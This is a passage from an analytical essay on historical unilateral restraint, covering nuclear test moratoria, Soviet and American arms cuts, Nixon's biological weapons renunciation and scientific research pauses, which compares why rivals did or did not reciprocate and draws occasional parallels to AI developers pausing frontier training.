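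This pledge also followed a long series of tests. The United States had finished its atmospheric tests in November 1962, and the Soviet Union had held its last on 25 December. Kennedy cancelled no tests that were under way, and American underground testing continued. But the pledge covered only tests that other countries could detect without inspectors, so the Soviet Union did not have to trust Kennedy to keep it.

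Khrushchev called the speech the best by an American president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he accepted the idea of a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which he had rejected until that spring. Negotiators met in Moscow in mid-July, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech.

"The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, treats these months as a real-world trial of ideas like Osgood's. It traces a series of small steps by both sides, including a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow and, in October, an American decision to sell wheat to the Soviet Union. Etzioni argued that symbolic gestures came first and reduced the hostility that had blocked negotiation. The process slowed in the autumn, when West Germany and other allies objected,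 an American election year was approaching, and the administration worried that the public expected too much too soon.

According to an essay from Harvard's Belfer Center, Kennedy's approach did work, but Etzioni missed steps that continued under President Johnson. Some of these steps were less unilateral than they looked. The two governments didn't negotiate them in detail or verify them, but they consulted informally before announcing each one, according to Russia Matters. This makes the episode a better model for developers that can talk privately than for a developer that pauses and waits for a rival to respond.

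The pledge also probably did not cause the treaty. In the same speech, Kennedy announced that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow. Secret messages between the three had led to that agreement. The United States had proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so the terms were familiar. The main change was that Khrushchev would now accept them.

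Khrushchev had several reasons to want a limited test ban. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. According to the New York Review of Books, he was also politically weak and badly needed relief from the cost of the arms race. His quarrel with China was getting worse, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought he wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. The two sides had also failed to agree on inspections for a complete ban. The Soviet Union would accept two or three a year, while Kennedy was prepared to go down to six or perhaps five. A limited ban avoided this problem by still allowing underground tests.

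The speech may well have affected the timing, and Burr and Montford say that it helped break the ice. If so, it influenced a rival that already had reasons to agree, and it offered a step both sides could verify. The treaty protected people from fallout, but it made underground testing routine, and France and China refused to sign.

### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985 to 1987

The next major unilateral halt lasted much longer, but the United States did not stop its own tests in return. In July 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He invited the United States to join and kept extending the moratorium after it refused.

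| Announced | Moratorium to last until |
|---|---|
| July 1985 | 1 January 1986 |
| January 1986 | 31 March 1986 |
| March 1986 | First American test after 31 March |
| May 1986 | 6 August 1986 |
| August 1986 | 1 January 1987 |
| December 1986 | First American test of 1987 |

American officials said, as they had in 1958, that the Soviet Union had stopped at a convenient moment. That objection became weaker as the halt continued. The Soviet Union had held 27 tests in 1984, and at that rate it would have held about 40 more before it resumed in February 1987. It held 23 in the rest of that year, roughly its normal number, so it didn't quickly make up for the tests it had missed. An observer could reasonably have doubted the halt in its first few months and still taken it seriously over the next year.

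The United States held about two dozen tests in the meantime. One of them, on 22 March 1986, led Gorbachev to warn that the Soviet Union would have to resume testing if the Americans tested again after the end of the month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects Soviet Talks on Test Ban*. The Americans tested again on 10 April. The Soviet government said it was no longer bound by its moratorium but held no test, and in May, after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, Gorbachev extended the moratorium again. His patience may have made him look more sincere, but it also gave the United States less reason to stop testing too, because the Soviet Union was holding back regardless of what the Americans did.

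### Why Washington refused

Many American officials saw the moratorium as propaganda. FBIS Trends (1986), a US government analysis of foreign media, judged that the August extension was aimed mainly at Western critics of President Reagan. Gorbachev had already answered this charge in April, in a conversation with visiting members of Congress published by the National Security Archive. He asked why, if his proposals were propaganda, the United States did not "test his intentions" by accepting them.

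But the United States would probably have refused even if it had trusted him completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reported that a State Department spokesman said a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies. The administration held that as long as the country depended on nuclear weapons, it needed tests to keep them reliable and to develop new ones. Gorbachev argued for the halt on the grounds that nuclear weapons can't be upgraded without tests, and Washington rejected the halt partly for that same reason. In the terms used earlier, the United States was a racer on this issue, so proof that its rival was a conditional cooperator could not have persuaded it to stop testing.

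Soviet leaders had long resisted foreign inspectors, but on 5 December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan offering to admit them if the United States joined the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. Reagan replied with a letter that his aides called "conciliatory", according to Time, and suggested that experts discuss verification.

### The seismic stations

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. The organisers wanted to show that verification was not an obstacle to a moratorium or a ban, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). They also wanted better estimates of the size of tests, because a 1974 treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons and American officials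 had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding that limit.

Within weeks, seismologists from the University of California, San Diego, had placed instruments near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They were the first Western monitors at a Soviet nuclear test site, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. The Soviet Union was not testing, so there were no explosions to record, but the scientists could measure the background noise and how seismic waves travelled through the region, and so judge how small an explosion they could detect.

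The stations made the moratorium more informative because they let outsiders check part of it directly and showed that Gorbachev would accept something his predecessors had refused. A government that intended to keep racing could have announced a moratorium just as easily, but it would have had more to lose by letting foreign scientists work beside its test site.

In *Sovetsko-amerikanskii proekt* ("The Soviet-American project"), a Russian history of the work, Amramina and Pilipenko credit it with reviving stalled verification talks. They say it demonstrated the value of seismic monitoring and undermined claims that Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. That may give the scientists a little too much credit, since Gorbachev had offered inspections and Reagan had proposed expert talks months before the NRDC's agreement. Still, the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites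 in 1988, and the 1974 treaty came into force in 1990 with stronger verification provisions.

The moratorium also had some influence in Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest tests, but it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February.

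### From moratoria to a treaty

The Soviet Union held its last test on 24 October 1990 at Novaya Zemlya. On 5 October 1991 Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium and asked the United States to do the same. This was an easy promise to make by then, because the Soviet Union had held no test for almost a year and a mass protest movement in Kazakhstan had helped close the Semipalatinsk site in August. The Soviet Union broke up that December, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, kept extending the moratorium.

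France had last tested in July 1991. In April 1992 its government suspended that year's tests in the Pacific and called on the other nuclear powers to show similar restraint. France gave up more than the Soviet Union had with its announcement, because France still had a working test site and a series of tests planned.

The American halt came from Congress. Burr and Montford credit President George H. W. Bush with ordering it, but he opposed the measure and signed it on 2 October 1992 as part of a larger spending bill. The United States had held its last test nine days earlier. The law had three main parts:

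- It stopped all tests until 1 July 1993.
- It then allowed up to 15 tests, mainly for safety, before the end of September 1996.
- It banned tests after that date unless another country tested.

The law also stopped Britain, which had no test site of its own and used the one in Nevada.

Lewis (2018) argues that Gorbachev's moratorium led to the negotiations on a comprehensive ban. The moratorium probably helped, since supporters of the American law could point out that Russia and France had already stopped. But the House had voted for restrictions in 1986, and by 1992 the Cold War was over and the United States had less need of new warheads. Congress would probably have limited testing fairly soon anyway, though the moratoria made it easier to argue for a complete halt.

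### China and France keep testing

China didn't join and held nine tests between May 1992 and July 1996, the larger of which anyone with seismometers could detect. President Clinton had extended the American moratorium in July 1993 on the understanding that no other country would test. When China tested that October, he ordered preparations for an American test but extended the moratorium again the following March. The United States never used any of the 15 tests the law allowed.

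By 1996, China had conducted fewer than 50 nuclear tests, while the United States had conducted more than 1,000. A few more Chinese tests did little to threaten the other nuclear powers, so Clinton could tolerate them more easily than Kennedy could have tolerated Soviet testing in 1961.

President François Mitterrand suspended French nuclear tests, but his successor, Jacques Chirac, resumed them. In June 1995 Chirac announced up to eight tests, saying that France would then stop permanently and sign a comprehensive ban. French scientists wanted data that would let them rely on simulation afterwards. France held six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and ended the series early after worldwide protests and boycotts. In Patell and Guest's terms this was a type shift. Mitterrand had been sincere enough, but he could not bind his successor.

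By 1995, countries without nuclear weapons were pressing hard for a test ban treaty. That May, they agreed to make the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, and the nuclear powers accepted a goal of completing a test ban by the end of 1996. China conducted a nuclear test four days later and its last one on 29 July 1996. It announced a moratorium starting the next day and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September, along with the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

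The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The moratoria therefore remained voluntary after 1996, although the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had signed the treaty and an international network of monitoring stations was being built to detect violations.

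## Unilateral arms cuts, renunciations and scientific moratoria

Besides halting nuclear tests, governments have tried to reassure their rivals by sending soldiers home or destroying weapons, and competing scientists have agreed to put off dangerous experiments. Rivals could see whether some of these promises were kept, but had to take the sender's word for others.

### Khrushchev's troop cuts

The Soviet Union announced four large cuts in its armed forces between 1955 and 1960, and none of them depended on a Western response.

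| Announced | Men to be cut |
|---|---|
| August 1955 | 640,000 |
| May 1956 | 1,200,000 |
| January 1958 | 300,000 |
| January 1960 | 1,200,000 |

The first three cuts brought Soviet forces down from about 5.8 million to 3.6 million. In May 1956 the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1956) attributed the latest cut to the nuclear stalemate and a mixture of political and economic motives, and predicted that Moscow would use it in a propaganda campaign for similar Western cuts. The following month, a letter from the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, to President Eisenhower reportedly implied that the Soviet Union might go further if the United States reduced its forces without waiting for an agreement on inspection (Papers Past).

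Eisenhower (1956), in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, welcomed the Soviet force reduction but doubted that cuts governments made in their own national interests would do much to remove fear. He wanted the two sides to exchange military information and inspect each other from the air, which the Soviet Union had rejected as spying. He added that the United States had been shrinking its forces since 1945, except during the Korean War. Any further American cut would therefore have been hard to recognise as a response to the Soviet one.

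Khrushchev gave his reasons for the 1960 cut in a memo to the Soviet leadership, *Copy of a Note from N. S. Khrushchev* (1959). He argued that missiles could now defend the country, so a huge army was a waste of money. He also hoped to reassure people, because he thought the army's size frightened even those in the West who sincerely wanted to disarm. But he wanted the cut whether or not the West followed, and expected that Western countries that kept large armies would only damage their own economies. He proposed spreading the cut over up to two years, so that the leadership could see how things developed before completing it.

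A Soviet leader who wanted to exploit Western restraint could have made the same cut for the same reasons. The CIA worked out most of this without seeing the memo. A week after the public announcement, its *Some Implications of Khrushchev's Speech to the Supreme Soviet* (1960) predicted that Khrushchev would probably carry out the cut. It said that the cut made good military and economic sense, that the released men would virtually solve a labour shortage, and that total military spending would probably still rise slightly because of new weapons. Schnitzer's *West European comments on Soviet posture* (1960) found much the same view in the West European press.

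Khrushchev told the American ambassador that he had needed all his authority to persuade the Soviet military, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. But *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018), which draws on Soviet archives, found no opposition when the leadership discussed the plan. Officers may well have objected elsewhere, and the CIA had heard that they did. Still, anyone making a concession has a reason to exaggerate how difficult it was.

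American intelligence had difficulty counting Soviet troops. When Khrushchev announced that he had 3,623,000 men, the CIA's latest estimate was 4,265,000, an error as large as the whole Soviet cut of 1955. After reviewing its evidence, American intelligence found Khrushchev's figure "substantially correct", according to the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate*, although it could not establish any of the component figures precisely.

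Khrushchev hoped the United States would respond at a summit in Paris in May 1960, but the meeting collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. On 8 July 1961 he suspended the cuts, blaming a Western military build-up over Berlin, according to Real Time 1960s' *Tough talk from Khrushchev*. Two days later he told his scientists that nuclear tests would resume.

The cuts did make the Soviet Union less dangerous in one respect. A 1968 CIA memorandum, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*, concluded that the reductions of the early 1960s had probably made the existing Soviet plan for a war in Europe unworkable, because the plan relied on combat-ready divisions in the western Soviet Union. So the Americans seem to have judged Khrushchev's motives fairly well, but they may have focused too little on what he was giving up.

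### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins. By then the army had seven agents in its stockpile, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, and its programme had just reached fruition after 25 years, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Soviet Union also had advanced biological weapons, as Tucker and Mahan (2009) point out in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*.

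The United States lost less than this suggests, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and the programme had become a public embarrassment. But the army destroyed its stocks, so Nixon's decision was much harder to reverse than a test moratorium.

The Soviet Union responded by dropping its insistence on banning chemical and biological weapons together. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing or producing germs for warfare, and it became one of the treaty's three official custodians. It then secretly broke the treaty and expanded its research, as David Hoffman recounts in his history *The Dead Hand* (excerpted online by vipulmb, 2012). Much of the new work went on inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed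 the deaths on bad meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A laboratory that grows germs for weapons also looks much like one that makes vaccines. Signing was therefore very weak evidence of a government's intentions. Suppose 95% of cooperators and 90% of racers would sign such a treaty. A rival that was 30% confident that a government was a cooperator before it signed should be about 31% confident afterwards.

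The Soviet Union couldn't check what the Americans had done either. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. The United States had made a sincere and substantial sacrifice, but it earned little trust from the people running the rival programme.

Nixon could risk being wrong about the Soviet Union because American security didn't depend on a Soviet response. A developer that pauses frontier training is in a weaker position. If its rival responds by promising to stop some research that outsiders can't see, the developer learns very little from the promise and may lose its lead by relying on it.

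### Gorbachev's withdrawal from Eastern Europe

In his *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, delivered on 7 December, Gorbachev said the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men within two years, without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them by 1991, and to withdraw assault landing and river-crossing units.

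The choice of units was more impressive than the number of men. The Soviet Union was cutting only a tenth of its about 5.1 million people under arms and withdrawing about a tenth of its 500,000 troops in Eastern Europe. But the six divisions made up more than 40% of its tank divisions there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*.

Kydd counts this among the costly signals that persuaded the West to trust Gorbachev. Tanks and river-crossing units are especially useful for advancing quickly into another country's territory. A government that planned to attack or intimidate Western Europe would lose a great deal by removing them, while one that only wanted to defend itself would lose much less. Khrushchev's cuts involved no such difference, because missiles could replace the soldiers whatever he intended.

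The first American reactions were nevertheless sceptical. A senior Pentagon official called the move "promising" but wanted to study it, while other military sources worried that it would lull NATO into complacency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin 'Gift' of Troop Cut* (1988). In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation pointed out that a shortage of eligible recruits was making such a large force hard to maintain anyway, and asked whether the Soviet Union would cut combat troops or construction brigades.

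Western governments could check that by watching, since the departure of a tank division is hard to hide. American intelligence followed the withdrawals. In April 1990 the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the American government, judged in *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact Soviet Union* that the unilateral cuts had fundamentally degraded Soviet military strength.

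The new American president, George H. W. Bush, took several months to respond. He had asked for time to review the issues, and some of his officials suspected that Gorbachev was trying to divide the United States from allies such as West Germany, according to the introduction to another National Intelligence Council memorandum. The National Security Archive (2008) argues that the two sides lost at least a year of possible arms reductions because of this hesitation. In May 1989 Bush proposed cutting American combat forces in Europe by about a fifth if the Soviet Union cut its own to the same ceiling. NATO put off a decision on new short-range nuclear missiles. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe.

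It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the December speech. Talks on conventional forces were already being prepared. Gorbachev was also holding contested elections and easing censorship at home, and in the autumn of 1989 he let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops. The West may have learned more from those decisions than from the withdrawal of six divisions. The speech had a quicker effect on Western voters. According to the National Security Archive, senior Italian officials complained that defence spending would be harder to maintain because the public saw the threat as shrinking.

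### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed, but it made the American government worry about who controlled the thousands of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use on the battlefield or at sea. Negotiating a treaty on them would have taken years. On 27 September Bush announced that the United States would act on its own and challenged the Soviet Union to take similar steps.

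| Announcement | Main pledges |
|---|---|
| Bush, 27 September 1991 | Destroy all ground-launched tactical weapons; remove tactical weapons from ships and attack submarines; take bombers off alert |
| Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads; remove tactical weapons from ships; take bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert; stop nuclear tests for a year |
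| Bush, 28 January 1992 | Limit the new B-2 bomber to 20 aircraft; cancel a small long-range missile |
| Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 | Confirm Gorbachev's pledges; destroy a third of naval tactical weapons and half of those for aircraft |

Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal". Bush's first announcement required a Soviet answer only to its proposals for talks and for a further treaty on long-range weapons. Koch also notes that Moscow and the closest American allies heard about the plan only hours before the speech. Washington and Moscow therefore had no time to negotiate matching pledges.

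By the end of the day after Bush's speech, no American bombers were on alert for the first time in over 30 years (Koch, 2012). Gorbachev replied within eight days, largely category by category. This is an unusually clear example of reciprocation because both the content and the date of his reply connect it to Bush's announcement. The speed of the exchange also shows that a six-week pause can be long enough for a willing rival to respond.

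By July 1992 the United States had brought home its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and removed tactical weapons from its ships. The Soviet military had moved its tactical weapons from the other republics to Russia by May. The American stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, although some of the weapons removed were due to be retired anyway. Together the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, describes these as the deepest nuclear reductions to date.

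Nobody could verify all of this. The pledges were not legally binding and did not provide for inspections. Satellites can photograph bombers parked without their weapons, but not the dismantling of warheads, which happens inside closed plants. Russia later said it had cut its tactical weapons by three-quarters, but it did not publish the numbers. In 2004 an American official voiced concern that Russia had not kept all of its promises.

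The initiatives also suited both governments. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, so the United States had little use for nuclear artillery in Germany. Soviet and then Russian leaders wanted the weapons out of republics that were becoming independent. Each side mainly needed to know that it wouldn't be disarming alone, and Bush's speech gave Gorbachev that assurance. The speech might have achieved much less with a rival that still wanted the weapons.

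### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists in different laboratories compete to publish first, so in some respects they are more like AI companies than governments. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that the resulting bacteria might spread disease. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already postponed one of his experiments in 1971 after a colleague objected.

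In April 1974 Berg met seven other scientists at MIT, and in July their group published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on only the experiments they considered most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these used animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed much of the technique, so some of the researchers with the biggest head start were giving it up.

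Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg (1995) used the same words two decades later, but he was hardly a neutral judge, and nobody inspected the laboratories. Still, biologists had little reason to cheat in secret. They got no credit for an experiment until they published it, and publishing a forbidden one would have revealed the violation to journals, funders and colleagues, who could have punished them.

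Researchers gave up fairly little under the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. It lasted about seven months, and they could continue with other recombinant DNA work. Its clear purpose was to give scientists time to hold a conference on the risks. They met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the danger.

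### The pause on H5N1 research

In 2011 the public learned that Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1, a deadly bird flu virus, so that it spread more easily between mammals. An American advisory board asked the laboratories to leave parts of their results out of their papers, and many people questioned whether they should have done the work at all.

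On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers from around the world announced a 60-day pause on research that could produce H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) say in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* that they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and the precautions they took, and to let governments review their rules.

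Those reviews took much longer than 60 days. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* reports that the researchers ended the pause on 23 January 2013, after just over a year, saying that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. No authority had imposed or enforced the pause, but the researchers depended on funders who could refuse to pay for more experiments. These funders were also an important audience for the pause. Collins and Fauci, the heads of the National Institutes of Health and its infectious disease institute, publicly praised the researchers for stopping.

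When the moratorium ended, laboratories in some countries could resume work, but research in the United States remained on hold because the government had not finished its rules, according to HealthDay's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* (2013). Kawaoka, who was still waiting, argued that the research would help the world prepare for a pandemic. "The greater risk is not doing research," he said in Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume*. A joint pause by AI developers under different governments could also end for some of them before others.

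### How far the scientists resemble companies

Both moratoria show that competitors can pause work without a treaty or inspectors. They are weaker evidence that one competitor's pause will persuade another to follow. Fouchier and Kawaoka signed the same statement, so neither had to stop first and hope for a response. Berg's group did ask others to follow, but it spoke for many of the leading researchers and had the support of major scientific institutions.

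The scientists were also risking much less than a company or a government would. A virologist who waits a year may lose a grant or see someone else publish first. An AI company could lose customers and investors, and its government might worry about losing a military advantage. A company can also profit from a better model without publishing how it was made, so it has more to gain than a scientist does by training in secret.

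Commercial interest in recombinant DNA was already growing during the moratorium. In November 1974, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's basic technique. This did not violate the moratorium, which covered only certain experiments. In 1976, Boyer co-founded Genentech to make drugs with the technique. By 1977, several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin under the safety rules that had replaced the moratorium. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified for the purpose. The researchers later destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material.

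## Why some gestures were answered and others were not

Rivals answered some of these gestures within days and left others unanswered for years. The table compares ten cases in which one side moved first. It omits the H5N1 pause because the competing laboratories announced it together. Many entries are judgements that another reader might make differently.

| Gesture | Cost to sender | Convenient moment? | Could rivals check it? | Specific, affordable request? | Receiver's own reason to stop? | Result |
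|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev's troop cuts, 1955–60 | Moderate | Yes | Roughly | No | Little | No matching cuts |
| Soviet test halt, 1958 | Low | Yes | Mostly | By the autumn | Some | American pause after seven months |
| Kennedy's test pledge, 1963 | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treaty in eight weeks |
| Nixon on biological weapons, 1969 | Moderate | Partly | No | Yes | No | Soviet signature, then secret expansion |
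| Recombinant DNA letter, 1974 | Moderate | No | Through publications | Yes | Yes | Other laboratories complied |
| Gorbachev's test moratorium, 1985–87 | High | Only at first | Yes | Specific, not affordable | No | American refusal |
| Gorbachev's troop withdrawal, 1988 | High | Partly | Yes | No request | Some | American offer after five months |
| Bush's nuclear initiative, 1991 | Moderate | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes | Soviet answer in eight days |
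| Soviet and French test halts, 1991–92 | Low for Moscow, higher for Paris | Moscow yes, Paris no | Yes | Yes | Yes | American halt within a year |
| American test halt, 1992 | Low | Yes | Yes | Specific, not affordable | No | China tested until 1996 |

The factor that best matches the outcomes is whether the receiver had its own reasons to hold back. It had at least some reason in the six cases where it really held back, and little or none in the other four. The 1988 withdrawal fits this pattern least well, because the gesture itself created much of the reason. The United States had little reason to cut its forces in Europe while the Soviet tank divisions stayed where they were.

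In eight of the ten cases, whether the gesture was answered matches whether it came with a specific request that the other side could easily meet. Gorbachev asked for nothing in 1988 but eventually got an answer. The biological weapons case is a worse fit, because the Soviet Union could sign the treaty too easily. These two columns overlap, since a government can most easily give up what it no longer needs.

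How much the sender gave up doesn't predict whether a gesture was answered. Gorbachev's test moratorium was one of the biggest sacrifices and got nothing from the Reagan administration, while Kennedy's pledge required little and a treaty soon followed. Kennedy's pledge is also the strongest counterexample to the idea that a gesture has to come at an inconvenient moment. Nor does being easy to verify predict an answer, since the 1991 initiatives were barely verifiable but drew the fastest response from any government. Verification may matter more for whether the answer is honest, since the one clearly false answer concerned biological weapons, where outsiders could see least.

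### Signals that change beliefs

Kydd argues that the West came to trust Gorbachev because he made significant concessions, such as withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe. Charles Glaser, another international relations theorist, focuses more on weapons. A government that cuts its forces becomes less able to attack, which gives its rivals some evidence about whether it intends to.

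The dates when American leaders changed their minds fit this fairly well. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judge their adversaries' intentions. In December 1985, four months into the test moratorium, Reagan still thought Gorbachev was committed to traditional Soviet goals. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to reconsider in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted an American proposal on medium-range missiles that required the Soviets to cut more than the Americans. In 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections, an independent judiciary and term limits for officials. These two events persuaded both men that Soviet intentions had changed.

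*Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) uses archival records to study nine Soviet gestures. It concludes that American officials looked for signs that Soviet leaders were risking their own positions, because an autocrat can shift most other burdens onto the population. However, too much risk also weakened a signal. In 1988 American officials thought Gorbachev was sincere but might be overthrown, so they doubted that his policies would last. A rival developer might similarly doubt that a training pause would last if a chief executive ordered it against the wishes of the company's main investors.

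Even when officials believed a signal, they did not always change their policy. According to Bowen, they accepted that Khrushchev's 1960 troop cut was genuine but remained wary of Soviet intentions. They often thought such cuts would make the Soviet army more effective on a nuclear battlefield.

### Good behaviour explained away

A receiver may also refuse to learn from a gesture. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, assumed that decision-makers act on their image of a situation, which may be wrong. He studied John Foster Dulles, who tended to attribute friendlier Soviet conduct to weakness and so kept his low opinion of the Soviet Union. Bowen also found archival evidence that Dulles often dismissed Soviet gestures because he thought Moscow had no other choice.

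Dulles concluded that the Soviet Union was hostile if it behaved badly and weak if it behaved well. Someone who reasons this way is very hard to reassure. In terms of Bayes' rule, he expected a weakened racer to make concessions about as often as a cooperator would, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and a concession gave him almost no evidence of which one he faced.

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to fit new information into what they already believe. Deborah Larson's *Anatomy of Mistrust* argues that suspicion of this sort led the United States and the Soviet Union to miss agreements that both could have accepted. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, is an example. He wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given Reagan exactly the missile treaty he wanted, but he did not think that either the treaty or the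 withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union "has given up its long-term aggressive designs" (quoted in Yarhi-Milo).

Explaining a gesture away is sometimes reasonable. Khrushchev cut his army partly to save money. Reagan's officials also had grounds for distrust. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* quotes a presidential report of December 1985 that accused the Soviet Union of a "pattern" of breaking its commitments, including the 1963 test ban treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The accusation about biological weapons was correct. Sceptics could also change their minds. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Eisenhower and Dulles revised their view of the Soviet Union in 1956, three years after Stalin's death.

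### Leaders and analysts

In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), a book developing the same research, Yarhi-Milo argues that people in different jobs look at different evidence. Political leaders relied heavily on vivid impressions, especially of people they had met. Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits and came to call him a friend. He was also impressed when people he had privately asked Gorbachev to let out of the Soviet Union began to receive exit permits, although Gorbachev gave up very little by allowing this.

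The intelligence agencies concentrated on weapons and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz had. In an estimate issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

This may partly explain why the test moratorium made so little impression. Reagan learned nothing from it about Gorbachev as a person, and it removed no weapons from the arsenal the analysts were counting. Reagan hadn't asked for it either. In 1987, when he began publicly naming actions that would show a change in Soviet intentions, his list included leaving Afghanistan, freer emigration and the release of dissidents. A sender might do well to find out what its rival would consider convincing before choosing a gesture that requires a large sacrifice.

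Yarhi-Milo's article covers what American and British observers believed about their adversaries, but not how those beliefs affected policy. It therefore can't explain why Soviet leaders answered Bush so quickly in 1991.

### Legislators and scientists

Other historians look beyond presidents and their advisers. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that international networks of scientists and physicians had an important influence on Soviet arms control policy. Many observers disagree and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War.

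The seismic stations of 1986 offer some support for Evangelista's argument. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how the project grew out of meetings between American and Soviet physicists. One of the Soviet organisers, Evgeny Velikhov, was a close adviser to Gorbachev. Two months after the moratorium began, he proposed at a conference in Copenhagen that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions.

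The network also reached Congress. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who attended the Moscow workshop where the scientists planned the stations, worked with Representative Edward Markey on the test limits that the House passed in August 1986. Their measure would have stopped American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union reciprocated. Supporters needed another six years to find enough votes in the Senate.

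In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner draws on interviews with Reagan-era officials to argue that they listened to critics of the arms race. But public pressure did not persuade Reagan to halt nuclear testing. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate that about a million people rallied against the arms race in New York in June 1982, three years before Gorbachev stopped testing. These three physicists took part in the events they describe, so they may overrate what the scientists achieved. Their account is most convincing on how the Soviet Union made its offer verifiable and how Congress came to support a halt.

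### The hardest pair

Washington refused to match Gorbachev's 18-month nuclear test moratorium, but Moscow answered Bush's initiative of September 1991 in eight days. There are several possible explanations for the difference. By 1991 each government trusted the other more, the leaders knew each other, and neither side had much use for nuclear artillery in Europe.

In 1991, Bush began an exchange in which he and Gorbachev both gave up tactical nuclear weapons, including artillery shells. Gorbachev's reply also included a one-year halt to nuclear testing, which he asked the United States to join, but Bush went on testing until Congress forced a halt a year later. A lack of trust can't easily explain why Bush gave up the weapons but not the tests, since the same two governments were involved at the same time. His administration probably no longer needed the shells but still wanted the tests.

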